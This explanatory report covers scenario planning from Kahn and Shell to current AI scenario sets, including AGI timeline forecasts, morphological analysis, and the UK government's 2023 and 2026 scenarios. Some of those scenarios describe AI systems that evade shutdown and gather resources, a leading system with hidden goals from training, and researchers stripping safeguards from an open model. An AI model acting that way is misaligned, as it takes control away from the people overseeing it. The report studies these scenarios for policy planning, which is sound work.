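# Scenario planning and competing models of the future of advanced AI

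## What is scenario planning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without first agreeing on what it will be. Planners write several self-consistent descriptions of how the world might develop, then check a decision against all of them. Herman Kahn developed the technique for the US military in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch/Shell turned it into a business method in the early 1970s. Governments, including Britain's, have since written sets of scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI).

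A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, made to test plans and not necessarily to predict. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, that someone can later score. The two can contain the very same words. Suppose an oil company's staff write a page about a sudden shortage two years from now. If they publish it as a forecast and the shortage never comes, they were wrong. If they hand it to the refinery managers as a scenario, the point was to find out whether the refineries would still make money, and the page may have done its work even though nothing on it happened. (This also makes scenarios hard to mark. A writer who never commits to anything can never lose, which is a real cost of the method.)

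Researchers who study the future also distinguish between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A possible future is one that no known fact rules out. A plausible future is one for which somebody can give a believable chain of causes. A probable future is likely to occur, and a preferred future is one that somebody wants, however improbable it may be. Scenario planners work mostly with plausible futures. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes the method taught at Oxford's business school and says a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". This standard is loose, because what readers find believable depends on what they already believe. The article acknowledges that bias and missing knowledge affect such judgements, and the Finnish food company Fazer, one of its two cases, asked outside experts to vet its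 drafts.

Scenarios can be exploratory, predictive or normative. In an exploratory scenario, the writer starts in the present and follows a "what if" forward, usually down several branches. In a predictive scenario, the writer follows the course that seems most likely, so it is close to a forecast in story form. In a normative scenario, the writer picks a desired outcome and works backwards to the steps that could produce it. Gaston Berger, a contemporary of Kahn's in France, wrote normative scenarios as guides for public policy.

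Scenario planning makes most sense under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the range of outcomes. A casino running a roulette table does not face deep uncertainty, because everyone accepts the same odds even though nobody can predict where the ball will land. Ramirez and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can judge what is probable at all under deep uncertainty, though other planners dispute this.

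A lens is a set of assumptions about what advanced AI is and what drives its effects, and it determines what an observer notices. Most people do not know which lens they are using. Ramirez and colleagues use a related term, "ghost scenario", for the unwritten future that an organisation's current strategy takes for granted. At Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, the strategy team identified the ghost scenario from surveys and interviews with executives. It was a continuation of current trends, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The team then wrote three alternatives set in 2040. Because Unum's customers are employers, these varied the two assumptions that could make the firm's plan fail: whether AI mainly displaces workers or mainly creates skilled jobs, and how far the government intervenes in the labour market.

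### Kahn, Wack and Shell

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. He wrote stories about the future, which he called scenarios, as if people living in that future had written them. In one of the most controversial, he suggested that a country could win a nuclear war. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the technique to society and public policy more broadly.

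Pierre Wack, who ran planning at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and wondered how a company could use it. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes him as a former magazine editor with a taste for Eastern mysticism. He and his colleague Edward Newland came to define scenario planning at Shell.

Shell at the time planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered the whole chain from the oil well to the petrol station, looked six years ahead, and assumed that current trends would continue. Wack (1985) objected in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today. This is usually true, but when it isn't, their forecasts fail just when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy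 would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%. Wack thought planners should accept the uncertainty and reason about it, since he doubted that better techniques or cleverer forecasters would solve the problem.

Wack's first attempts at scenarios went badly. For France, he combined two unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, into four scenarios. Shell's planners later made four for the whole group: a surprise-free scenario, one in which producer governments tripled their tax take, one with low growth, and one in which coal and nuclear energy took market share from oil. These were consistent and covered a wide range, but the top managers could not use them. Wack concluded that the planners had only put numbers on obvious uncertainties (oil at $20 or $40) and returned them to the managers without analysing them.

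It helped to identify the "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, flooding will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Wack's team looked for the equivalent in oil. For each exporting country, they compared the size of its reserves with its government's ability to spend the revenue usefully, and found no country with plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more than it had any reason to. Import demand in the United States, Europe and Japan was also climbing fast. The team concluded that producers would hold back output and that prices would rise steeply.

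In September 1972 the planners showed the top managers two families of scenarios. In the A family, a supply disruption occurred in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. The B family spelled out what would have to be true for business as usual to continue, and the planners wrote it largely to show how implausible that was. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", required enormous oil finds in every province at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves to supply their customers, and no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to absorb them.

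Managers liked the presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. This shocked Wack and led him to the central idea of his articles. Managers act on a private picture of how the world works, which he called the microcosm, and a scenario that doesn't change that picture achieves nothing, however accurate it proves. So the planners redesigned the set in 1973. They made the disruption the baseline and named it "the rapids". Continued calm appeared only in two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 or 15 years so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. Wack's second *Scenarios* article (1985) opens with a similar failure, in which a well-known futurist presents six scenarios and Wack, pressed for his opinion, calls them impenetrable.

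In a passage that Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) reproduces, Wack writes that scenarios are for understanding risks in advance and for discovering options the planner had not known about. He considers the second purpose more important in the long run.

The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the A family of scenarios. Advocates of scenario planning have cited Shell's story ever since, but it deserves some caution because Wack directed the work he describes, and most of the testimony for the method's value comes from this one company. He also writes that the embargo convinced any managers who still doubted, so some of the change of mind he wanted beforehand came afterwards.

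Shell's planners made forecasts as well as scenarios, although Harvard Business Review fairly says that predicting the future was never really the purpose of their planning. By 1973, Wack's team was sure that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade, and told the company so. The team wrote scenarios for what it didn't think it could forecast, including when prices would rise, how far, and how everyone else would react.

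### Why AI suits the method

Experts disagree about which elements of advanced AI's future are predetermined. Their disagreement is clearest in the dates they give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Nearly every forecaster defines AGI differently, and the differences matter a good deal. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters also track a more modest measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

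Two groups published forecasts in 2026 that differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of an April–May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good forecasting record. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a small team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It concerns a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

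| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that such AI exists (median probability 80%) | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
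| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same (also 80%) | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, first quarter | Automated coder | Not clearly stated at the time | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, second-quarter update | Automated coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

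Anyone who lifts the years 2028 and 2050 out of this table and sets them against each other will find a gap of 22 years, and much of it is an illusion. Writing software inside one company is a far smaller thing than outdoing strong professionals in every office occupation at a tolerable price. The conditions differ as well. In its second-quarter update the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing things down, and decided that from then on they would not. The experts' 2050, for its part, leaves out the worlds in which the panel never agrees that AGI has arrived. An 80% chance of arrival before 2100, half of it falling by 2050, comes to roughly a 40% chance by 2050. (Multiplying the medians of two separate questions is crude, but it shows which way the correction runs.)

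Still, the different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which if anything requires more skill than the institute's definition. Halstead thinks that once AI starts to speed up work on hardware, this system is quite unlikely to arrive more than five years after the automated coder. Adding five years to his forecast for the coder gives the mid-2030s. The panel's median is about fifteen years later, and those fifteen years must come from the remaining differences in the forecasts' conditions or from a real disagreement about AI.

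It is hard to say which group has the better record. The institute also asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026, and the median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that the panel tends to underestimate the pace of progress, at least on this measure. The AI Futures Project has overestimated it. By the project's own grading, events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario its members published in 2025.

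### How much of the gap is definitional

RAND, Kahn's former employer, took up this question in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that ambiguity about definitions drives "some, but not all" of the disagreement. They don't estimate the share. Their review synthesizes other people's work, and language models drafted most of its prose, which the human researchers then checked.

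Some forecasts that seem to conflict are probably about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points in time: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

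Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. They attribute the 69-year gap in one place to the time that deployment takes, and in another to how the question was framed. If machines outperformed people at every task, which is one of the review's two definitions of high-level machine intelligence, 69 years would be a very slow roll-out. It seems at least as likely that many respondents had no settled view and based their answers on the wording.

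Forecasting platforms have a similar problem, because they need criteria that a referee can check. Sarma and colleagues found that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, where many volunteers make predictions, was about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the platform's definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because it omits long-horizon agency. A system might therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

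Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news item from AI Productivity, puts Eli Lifland's median at mid-2030, two years later than the median of Kokotajlo, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, for the same milestone.

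Better evidence comes from an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which everyone answered identically worded questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. For example, the median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. But a quarter of the experts gave 81%, as Sarma and colleagues report, and another quarter gave only 30%.

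Sarma and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up today's methods will produce AGI, how quickly the economy would absorb such systems, and how fast AI would improve after that. They do not expect evidence to settle these questions before governments have to act, so they advise using forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They also warn that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, put AGI one to four years away. If these forecasters are right, AGI could arrive before much of the preparation that the review recommends is complete.

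## How are sets of AI scenarios built?

Planners build a set of scenarios by choosing critical uncertainties and combining their possible values. A critical uncertainty is an unknown factor that greatly affects the outcome, such as how fast AI will improve or who will control it. Two uncertainties with two values each give four possible scenarios, five give 32, and nine give 512. That is too many to write out or test a policy against, so much of the work is discarding combinations.

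Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed the methods in use. It estimates that people can reason by hand about at most roughly four to six uncertainties, depending on how many values each can take.

### One or two uncertainties

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Anton Korinek varied only when AGI arrives. His three scenarios are business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic has similarly varied how difficult it is to make AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Sets like these are easy to remember and argue about, and they may be enough for a planner with one dominant worry.

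Scenario sets that vary only dates, or only difficulty, miss how the two interact. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three dates for AGI with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty, which gives nine scenarios, and points out that the better date may depend on the difficulty. Judged on dates alone, a 20-year wait for AGI looks preferable to a five-year one. But if safety turns out to be easy, the benefits of AGI may well exceed its dangers, and people might want it sooner.

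The best-known way to combine two uncertainties uses only the extremes of each, which gives a grid of four cells. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios along two such axes. Progress is either fast, with automated research leading to fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or gradual, with a plateau and narrower products. Development is either centralised, under one dominant actor, or decentralised, among several competitors. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and AI settles into useful but limited roles. In one ending, cheap local models spread peacefully. In the other, a group of researchers breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, and hackers use it to overwhelm small firms and city governments.

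CFG built its five scenarios from nine uncertainties and added the two axes, pace and concentration, to help readers find their way around. One clue to this is that the five scenarios don't fit neatly into the grid's four cells. A grid is a good way to guide readers, but anyone who assumes the scenarios were derived from it will think that they depend only on pace and concentration.

### Many uncertainties, one at a time

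Hua and Belfield wanted to know how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. They chose five variables: which input matters most to progress (algorithms, computing power or data), how fast AI develops, how capable it is, how many actors are near the front, and who these actors are and how they relate to one another. The first four have three values each and the last has six, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

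According to Convergence Analysis, they considered the variables' 18 values separately instead of examining all 486 combinations. (The last variable covers both whether the actors are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate, so they did allow for one interaction.) This may be enough for a narrow legal question. If enforcement fails whenever a single company is far ahead, a regulator can use that result without knowing anything about the other four variables. But this method could miss the flaw in a law that works when progress is rapid and when companies cooperate, but fails when both happen together.

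### Combining them and removing the contradictions

Morphological analysis keeps the interactions between uncertainties. The analyst lists the values that each uncertainty can take, forms all the combinations and removes the inconsistent ones. Contradictions usually show up between two values, so the analyst can mostly check pairs of values rather than whole combinations. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs to check, and ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations.

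CFG, for example, started with 25 uncertainties that could change major decisions about AI, then kept those in the middle of the chain of causes. It dropped public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan because they would matter mainly through their effects on other items, and job losses because they would largely follow from what AI can do. Nine remained, including automated AI research, safeguards against misuse, a reliable method of alignment (making AI systems share their developer's goals), powerful open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), US-Chinese rivalry and a binding international agreement. Each had a checkable definition. Automated research, for instance, counted as achieved once AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster.

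The team then discarded combinations by looking at pairs and triplets, and some of its reasons are open to dispute:

- It removed every world in which the US and China race for strategic advantage without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI wouldn't then become a national security priority. But governments can race towards something that they merely expect.
- It removed worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. CFG accepts that such worlds are plausible and left them out because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers.
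- Unless there was an international agreement, it removed worlds that combined a front-runner at least a year ahead of everyone with an American lead over China of less than a year. These do contradict each other if the front-runner is American. If it is Chinese they don't, so the rule quietly excludes a China that is a year ahead.

The second of these matters for anyone who uses the set, because they can't tell from the finished stories whether CFG considered a missing scenario impossible or unhelpful.

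CFG sorted the surviving combinations into about ten groups and drafted a scenario for each. It then revised the drafts considerably, partly in response to comments from twenty experts from universities, civil society and government. Some of the experts doubted that an arms race had to end in war, so CFG gave Arms Race a second ending with a long standoff. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, CFG also rewrote an ending of Takeoff to include a wider range of developers.

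Kilian and co-authors did more of the work by computer. Their 14 uncertainties have 47 possible values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs of values. They surveyed experts on each uncertainty and used software to find the four scenarios that best matched clusters in the answers. They named the scenarios "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and wrote a narrative for each.

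Convergence Analysis objects that the four scenarios are only as informative as the experts' forecasts, which can shift with the wording of a question. Planners write scenarios partly to look beyond what everyone expects, but a method that searches for clusters of expectations will tend to reproduce the common ones, because a future that hardly any expert foresees won't form a cluster.

### Causal diagrams

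*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and co-authors, maps its uncertainties in a diagram rather than reducing them to a handful of combinations. The diagram has 26 factors that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another, and each factor contains its own smaller model.

A planner with a set of stories has to judge what a policy would do in each one, whereas a planner with a diagram can change the factor that the policy acts on and follow the arrows to the probability of catastrophe. This is an advantage if the arrows are right. Convergence Analysis calls the method fragile, because a lot of work has to be done correctly before it gives any answer, and doubts that a simple diagram can capture complex, unprecedented events. It adds that safety engineers have moved away from simple cause-and-effect models. Managers may also find 26 linked factors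 harder to absorb than a few stories, and Wack's experience at Shell suggests that this is a significant drawback.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the office narrowed a long list of uncertainties to a few scenarios. A team of government scientists built the set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The office wanted the results in time for the AI Safety Summit that November, and it admits that it may have missed evidence because it worked quickly.

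The team identified 27 uncertainties through desk research and workshops, then grouped them into five. Each became an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability axis runs from AI systems that respond only when called on to early AGI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. The other axes cover access (from control by large technology companies to open access), safety, level of use, and global cooperation. The office calls these axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to get down to a manageable number.

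Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team tested each end of each axis against both ends of every other axis, for a total of 40 pairs. An incoherent pair rules out all eight combinations that contain it, since the other three axes can each take two values. The check left 13 combinations. Four well-chosen exclusions would be enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13, so a few judgements about pairs can largely determine what a government prepares for.

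Experts then voted on the 13 to choose five that were diverse and interesting. The team brought back intermediate values only after the vote, when it scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Axis, 2023 | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
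| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the release of highly capable open-source models leads to misuse and accidents. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the economy comes to depend on a system so general that nobody can test it for every use.

### The update of June 2026

By 2026 the scenarios were out of date. The low end of their capability axis described systems that act only when prompted, but real systems had become agents that plan and carry out long tasks. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces all five scenarios. It keeps the general method but does not report a new count of combinations or a new vote.

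The office now uses six uncertainties because it separated labour displacement from adoption. Peer reviewers had criticised the old arrangement, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The office also moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis, and renamed safety "security". Each axis runs from 1 to 5, and the ends mark the plausible range for 2030 rather than absolute limits, so a 1 on capability still means AI substantially better than today's.

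| Scenario, 2026 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 (2 in an annex) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. In both, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. They differ mostly in who has the technology and how much freedom people give it. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy, job losses fall mainly on junior staff, and defenders generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, open-weight models come close to the best proprietary ones. Businesses get cheap tools and many countries depend less on the United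 States. But criminals get the same tools, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are also a pair. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including some tasks that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, so unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and most firms automate many roles that can be done remotely. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Growth also suffers because people with less income spend less and much of the profit goes abroad.

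The Take-Off scenario is not paired with another scenario. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has developed hidden goals during training, and an arms race with China leads people to dismiss the warning signs. The economy grows fast while unemployment rises above recession levels.

Some of the rescoring corrects earlier mistakes. AI Disrupts the Workforce had a middling 3 for use, but its successor, Transformation Economy, has a 5 for adoption, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints because the office no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively. The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, which was possible because labour now has its own axis. When jobs and use shared an axis, there was no way to score a world in which nearly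 everyone uses AI and most people keep their jobs.

### A consistency check on a small grid

The Government Office for Science lists how the high and low values of each uncertainty relate to the other uncertainties. For example, it says that significant labour displacement would require higher adoption, that less capable AI would probably displace fewer workers, and that displacement could stay low even where adoption is high. The grid below is an illustration, not the office's own worksheet, and applies these statements to three of the six uncertainties, with two values each.

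| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Result | Nearest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep | Slow Burn |
| Low | Low | High | Remove | |
| Low | High | Low | Keep | None |
| Low | High | High | Doubtful | Open Frontier |
| High | Low | Low | Keep | None |
| High | Low | High | Remove | |
| High | High | Low | Keep | Augmented Growth |
| High | High | High | Keep | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |

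Ruling out the pairing of low adoption with high displacement removes two of the eight rows. Even this exclusion is questionable, since the office also says that uneven adoption could cause significant displacement. A strict analyst who reads "probably displace fewer workers" as a prohibition will remove the fourth row and begin to doubt Open Frontier, which has moderate adoption and displacement.

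In the fifth row, AI becomes very capable but people use it little, perhaps because of the law, public distrust or a lack of access. This combination passes the check, and the office acknowledges the possibility in its list of limitations, but none of the five new scenarios describes it. The old set had a similar scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with 5 for capability and 2 for use.

### What the five scenarios leave out

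The Government Office for Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because both old scenarios about very advanced AI covered systems that don't behave as their operators intend. The merger also removed two other combinations. The 2023 set had a world with very capable AI and good safety (Knife's Edge, with 5 and 4), and the 2026 set has none. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, the department therefore can't easily tell whether the cause was rapid progress or a misaligned system. The new set also has no scenario that combines the most capable AI with open access. The office expects higher capability to concentrate control, but it also notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones during a period of rapid progress and currently match them after about three months.

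Narrowing the set can also make a result of the selection look like a discovery. Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, but none of the five chosen in 2023 scored above 3 for it. The Government Office for Science then named stronger international collaboration as a low-regret measure, partly because a lack of global action made problems harder in these scenarios. That may well be true, but the set couldn't test it because it contained no cooperative world. The first key finding of 2026, that AI capabilities will continue to increase, has the same weakness, because the capability scale begins above today's level.

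Voting narrows the choice of scenarios further. The office's account of its method doesn't say which experts voted or how it counted the votes. Its criteria, diversity and interest, are sensible enough for a set meant to provoke thought, but they don't measure danger, so the vote might easily exclude a dull combination that would make a policy fail. Members of the public had no vote, but the office commissioned a research company to ask some of them about the five finished scenarios, and they ranked safety above capability.

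The choice of experts also differs between projects. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry, while the British reviewers in 2026 included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The two projects are not independent, however, so agreement between their scenarios is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected projects would be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the researcher Hamish Hobbs advised both, and CFG cites the 2023 British work to support its own method.

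Both British sets leave out new policy by the UK government, so that a department can use them as a baseline for judging what a new law would achieve. The Government Office for Science concedes that it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would need government action, so it deliberately included no largely favourable scenario in 2023. Readers could easily mistake the resulting gloom for a prediction, but it comes partly from the decision to leave out new policy.

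The rule that the scenarios contain no British policy intervention is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, allies including the "Five Eyes" countries have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so it seems to have helped negotiate the agreement. Leaving policy out also excludes a plausible chain of events in which AI harms people, the public gets angry and ministers restrict its use. The Government Office for Science says that societal trust could be one of the most important factors in adoption, particularly if it leads to government intervention, but that such intervention is out of scope.

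Morphological analysis can produce surprising combinations of the listed uncertainties, but it can't produce an uncertainty that nobody listed. The office partly addresses this with manual additions. In 2023 it attached "wildcards", or more radical outcomes, to each uncertainty, and in 2026 it advises departments to add shocks to the scenarios, such as a trusted policy failing or a leading company falling behind for good. The 2026 set still has gaps. In both slow scenarios, for instance, progress continues until 2028, so testing a plan against the set wouldn't reveal that the plan would fail if progress stalled next year.

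Users can narrow the range of scenarios further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high capability and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This choice was reasonable because the department was asking how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, but the exercise did not test the department's plans against an AI slowdown.

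### Counting the futures instead of voting on them

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the vote. The analyst first writes a model of a subject: the current situation, the events that can happen, what each actor wants, and a few "drivers" whose final values distinguish one future from another. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. A program then searches the possible chains of events and returns one story for each combination of driver values that it can reach.

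The measure of diversity is exact but narrow. A set scores one point for every distinct outcome on the drivers, and it scores zero if any two stories share an outcome. The program searches for the set with the highest score. Two stories that reach the same outcome by different routes count as the same, so analysts can't pad a set with variations. In each story, the events must also connect, the actors must serve their own aims, something the organisation cares about must change, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expects.

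Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the Middle East goes to war, which gives four possible outcomes. With a budget of three events, the program finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. Raising the budget to four events adds a story in which the cartel splits and war breaks out. The last outcome, a united cartel and no war, never appears because it is what Shell expected. An analyst who sets the budget too low will therefore miss futures that take more events to reach.

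The larger test covered wars among six countries, starting from data for January 1, 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight stories, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each is the ending of one story. In a second test, on shipping routes, the stories for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the possible events after the real ones had happened, so hindsight may have helped.

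This approach would presumably have kept all 13 consistent combinations in the British work of 2023 instead of asking experts to choose five. Officials would have had more scenarios to read, but experts' preferences would not have determined which ones. The count doesn't measure how different two futures are or which omission would do the most harm, and it depends on drivers that the analyst picks. The approach is also harder to apply to AI than to the two test cases, because people broadly agree on what it takes to start a war or close a canal. An AI version would require somebody to write down which events can lead to automated research or a loss of control, and experts disagree about those events.

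## Which paths could AI progress follow?

Most scenario sets treat the pace of AI progress as one uncertainty among several but rarely explain what would make progress slow or fast. To explain this, a planner needs a trajectory model, which is a mathematical or verbal rule for how AI capability changes over time.

Let A be the level of technology and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Most of the competing models are variations on four rules.

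| Path | Rule | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = gA | Progress stays proportional to the level already reached | Computer chips, whose power doubled roughly every two years for five decades |
| S-shaped | dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K) | There is a ceiling, K | Passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots |
| Faster than exponential | dA/dt = kAᵐ, with m above 1 | Each gain makes the next one more than proportionally easier | DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency rose at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |
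| Slowest input sets the pace | A = the smaller of X and Y | One input can't replace the other | A bakery with plenty of flour and a single oven |

The first three examples come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

On an exponential path, the doubling time never changes. An S-shaped path looks almost the same at first, but its proportional growth rate falls as A approaches the ceiling K, and is halved by the time A reaches half of K.

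On a faster-than-exponential path, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, because 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ... = 70. A would then be infinite at 70 months, which is impossible, so the rule must stop holding by then. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is one of several meanings the word has in discussions of AI. With m below 1, the same rule gives progress that keeps slowing but never stops. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to antibiotic discovery, which was fast from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once the easy finds ran out.

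The bakery is different because its growth can speed up or stall without warning. Extra flour doesn't raise output until somebody buys a second oven, and then output rises quickly until flour runs short. Someone who knew only last year's sales couldn't predict either change.

### Two years on from 12 hours

People extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other series. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the horizon doubles every D days, it will be 12 × 2^(t/D) hours after t days. Three defensible values of D give very different horizons after two years (730 days).

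| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 8.2 | About 3,500 hours | 88 |
| 4 months | Close to METR's trend since 2023 | 6 | About 770 hours | 19 |
| 207 days | Close to METR's original estimate of seven months | 3.5 | About 140 hours | 3.5 |

All three are exponential and come from METR's data. The answers differ by a factor of 25, mainly because the trend lines start in different years. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. METR (2026) gives 89 days since 2024, but the same calculation gave 109 days before METR revised its test tasks in January.

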